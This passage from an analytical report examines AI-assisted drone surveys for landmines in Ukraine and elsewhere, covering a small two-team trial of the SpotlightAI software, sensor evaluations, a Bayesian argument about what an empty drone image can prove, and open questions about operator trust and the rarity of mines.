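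The experiment shows little about expert operators. Its two experts had helped design or test the system and were not soldiers, and several volunteers outperformed them.

### Drone surveys in Ukraine

In Ukraine, survey teams fly drones over former battlefields and look for mines in the pictures. Norwegian People's Aid, a demining organisation, has used software called SpotlightAI for this since December 2023. Before that, its staff examined every picture and marked each suspected item by hand. Now, according to Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey*, the software marks the items and a person labels each one as confirmed, suspect or removed. By October 2025 the organisation had processed more than a million pictures and confirmed 17,625 finds. If analysts check only the marked items, this software also filters what they see.

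Htut's paper compares one two-person team that used the software with one that did not, over about six weeks in 2025. It supports a much more modest claim than the very large gain that Euromaidan Press reported from the organisation's research in *AI-powered drones deliver 800% productivity surge in Ukraine demining surveys* (2025).

| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours worked | 323.5 | 326 |
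| Villages or sites covered | 11 | 4 |
| Confirmed hazardous areas | 2 | 2 |
| Total size of those areas | 18,655 m² | 39,072 m² |
| Person-hours flying drones | 13.5 | 27 |
| Person-hours analysing drone pictures | 44.5 | 46 |

The team with the software mapped about twice as much hazardous land per hour, but the teams surveyed different villages, and each team's total came from only two areas, so one large minefield could account for the difference. Htut also measures accuracy by the share of surveyed land that a team declared hazardous, and the team with the software scored 2.85 times as high. But a team could raise this score by drawing the boundaries of hazardous areas too wide. The team with the software also flew for twice as long as the other team and spent hardly any more time on the pictures. This is the best sign of a benefit, though Htut doesn't claim it as a result.

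Htut also found that surveys using the software identified 76.4 per cent of the hazardous area found in a year, although teams used it at only 13.4 per cent of sites. Htut acknowledges that some of that area was probably counted twice. Teams may also have used the software mainly where they already expected mines.

The Decoder's *AI drones could help with mine clearance in Ukraine* gives a detection rate of about 90 per cent in tests under optimal conditions for technology from the company behind SpotlightAI. According to Scientific American, the software can't find mines that are deeply buried or under vegetation. Htut lists large anti-tank mines, small anti-personnel mines and rockets among the items it has detected, but gives no detection rate for any mine type or ground cover. An overall rate would be a poor substitute because an anti-tank mine on bare soil is much easier to see than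 a small mine in long grass.

A test field with known targets can provide such figures. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) compared nine types of sensor on such a field, using 34 datasets. It graded whether each target showed up only as an anomaly, as an identifiable anomaly, or as one that could be nothing else. These grades are useful to analysts, who need to know what an object is as well as where it is, but the study rated only the sensors, not analysts working with a classifier. RIT's *Advancing Operational Landmine Detection Through UAV-Based Multi-Sensor Sensing and Artificial Intelligence* describes work on showing operators how uncertain a classifier is, which might help analysts decide which marks to check most carefully.

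Other countries are starting to use similar methods. In February 2026 the Serbian Mine Action Centre's *UAS application in NTS* described a 36-hour course in combining drone images with other signs of contamination. The Institute for Security Studies' *New technologies to address explosive hazards in Africa* argues that drones and AI could speed up land release there, where funding fell in 2025. Neither document reports a trial of how well analysts and software find mines together.

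### Whether an empty picture can release land

A drone survey that shows no mines is evidence of safe ground only if the pictures would have shown the mines. Let p be the probability that a field is mined before the flight, and h the probability that the survey would reveal at least one mine if it were. If analysts see nothing, the remaining probability is

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)].

Suppose the probability p that an area contains mines is 20 per cent before a drone survey. On bare ground with mines laid on the surface, the chance h that the pictures would reveal them might be 90 per cent, and pictures showing no mines would lower the probability to about 2 per cent. In an overgrown field, h might be only 20 per cent, and the probability would still be about 17 per cent. Because the pictures could look equally clean in both cases, maps of drone surveys should show which ground the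 camera could see, as Quimby's display did for radar.

Ukraine's 2024 land release standard recognises drone and satellite imagery, according to the Ministry of Defence's *State standardization now recognizes the use of UAV and satellite imagery*. In the procedure that Htut describes, survey teams also interview local people and study records. If they find no evidence of contamination, they record no hazardous area and recommend removing the site from the national database. Imagery that shows no mines can therefore contribute to a decision not to search the ground, but it is not meant to be the only evidence. If the team confirms a hazardous area, technical survey and clearance normally follow. They may find mines that the software missed inside the boundary, but probably not those outside it.

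### Naval findings not yet tested on land

The land studies provide much stronger evidence on training than the naval ones because they measured how many buried targets soldiers found. They also show operators disregarding part of their equipment, much as some minehunters switch off their ATR. But Schweitzer and colleagues only observed this during a course, and did not vary the detector's errors to see what caused it.

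There appears to be no land equivalent of the experiments in which Knocton and colleagues changed an ATR's false-alarm rate or told participants what it was. The closest is Monfort and colleagues' tank-search experiment, which used neither soldiers nor buried targets. Researchers also don't seem to have measured whether deminers' trust in a detector predicts how they use it, or how often analysts and drone software miss the same mines.

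Another gap in the research is the effect of rarity, which could be large. Schweitzer and colleagues' test lanes had nine mines in 22.5 square metres. Norwegian People's Aid has released nearly 24 million square metres in Ukraine and removed nearly 1,300 mines, or about one for every 18,000 square metres. A soldier trained on the lanes expects another mine within a step or two, while a deminer may work for weeks without finding one. The Army could study this on its existing lanes by removing most of the dummy mines and counting how many of the others the soldiers miss.
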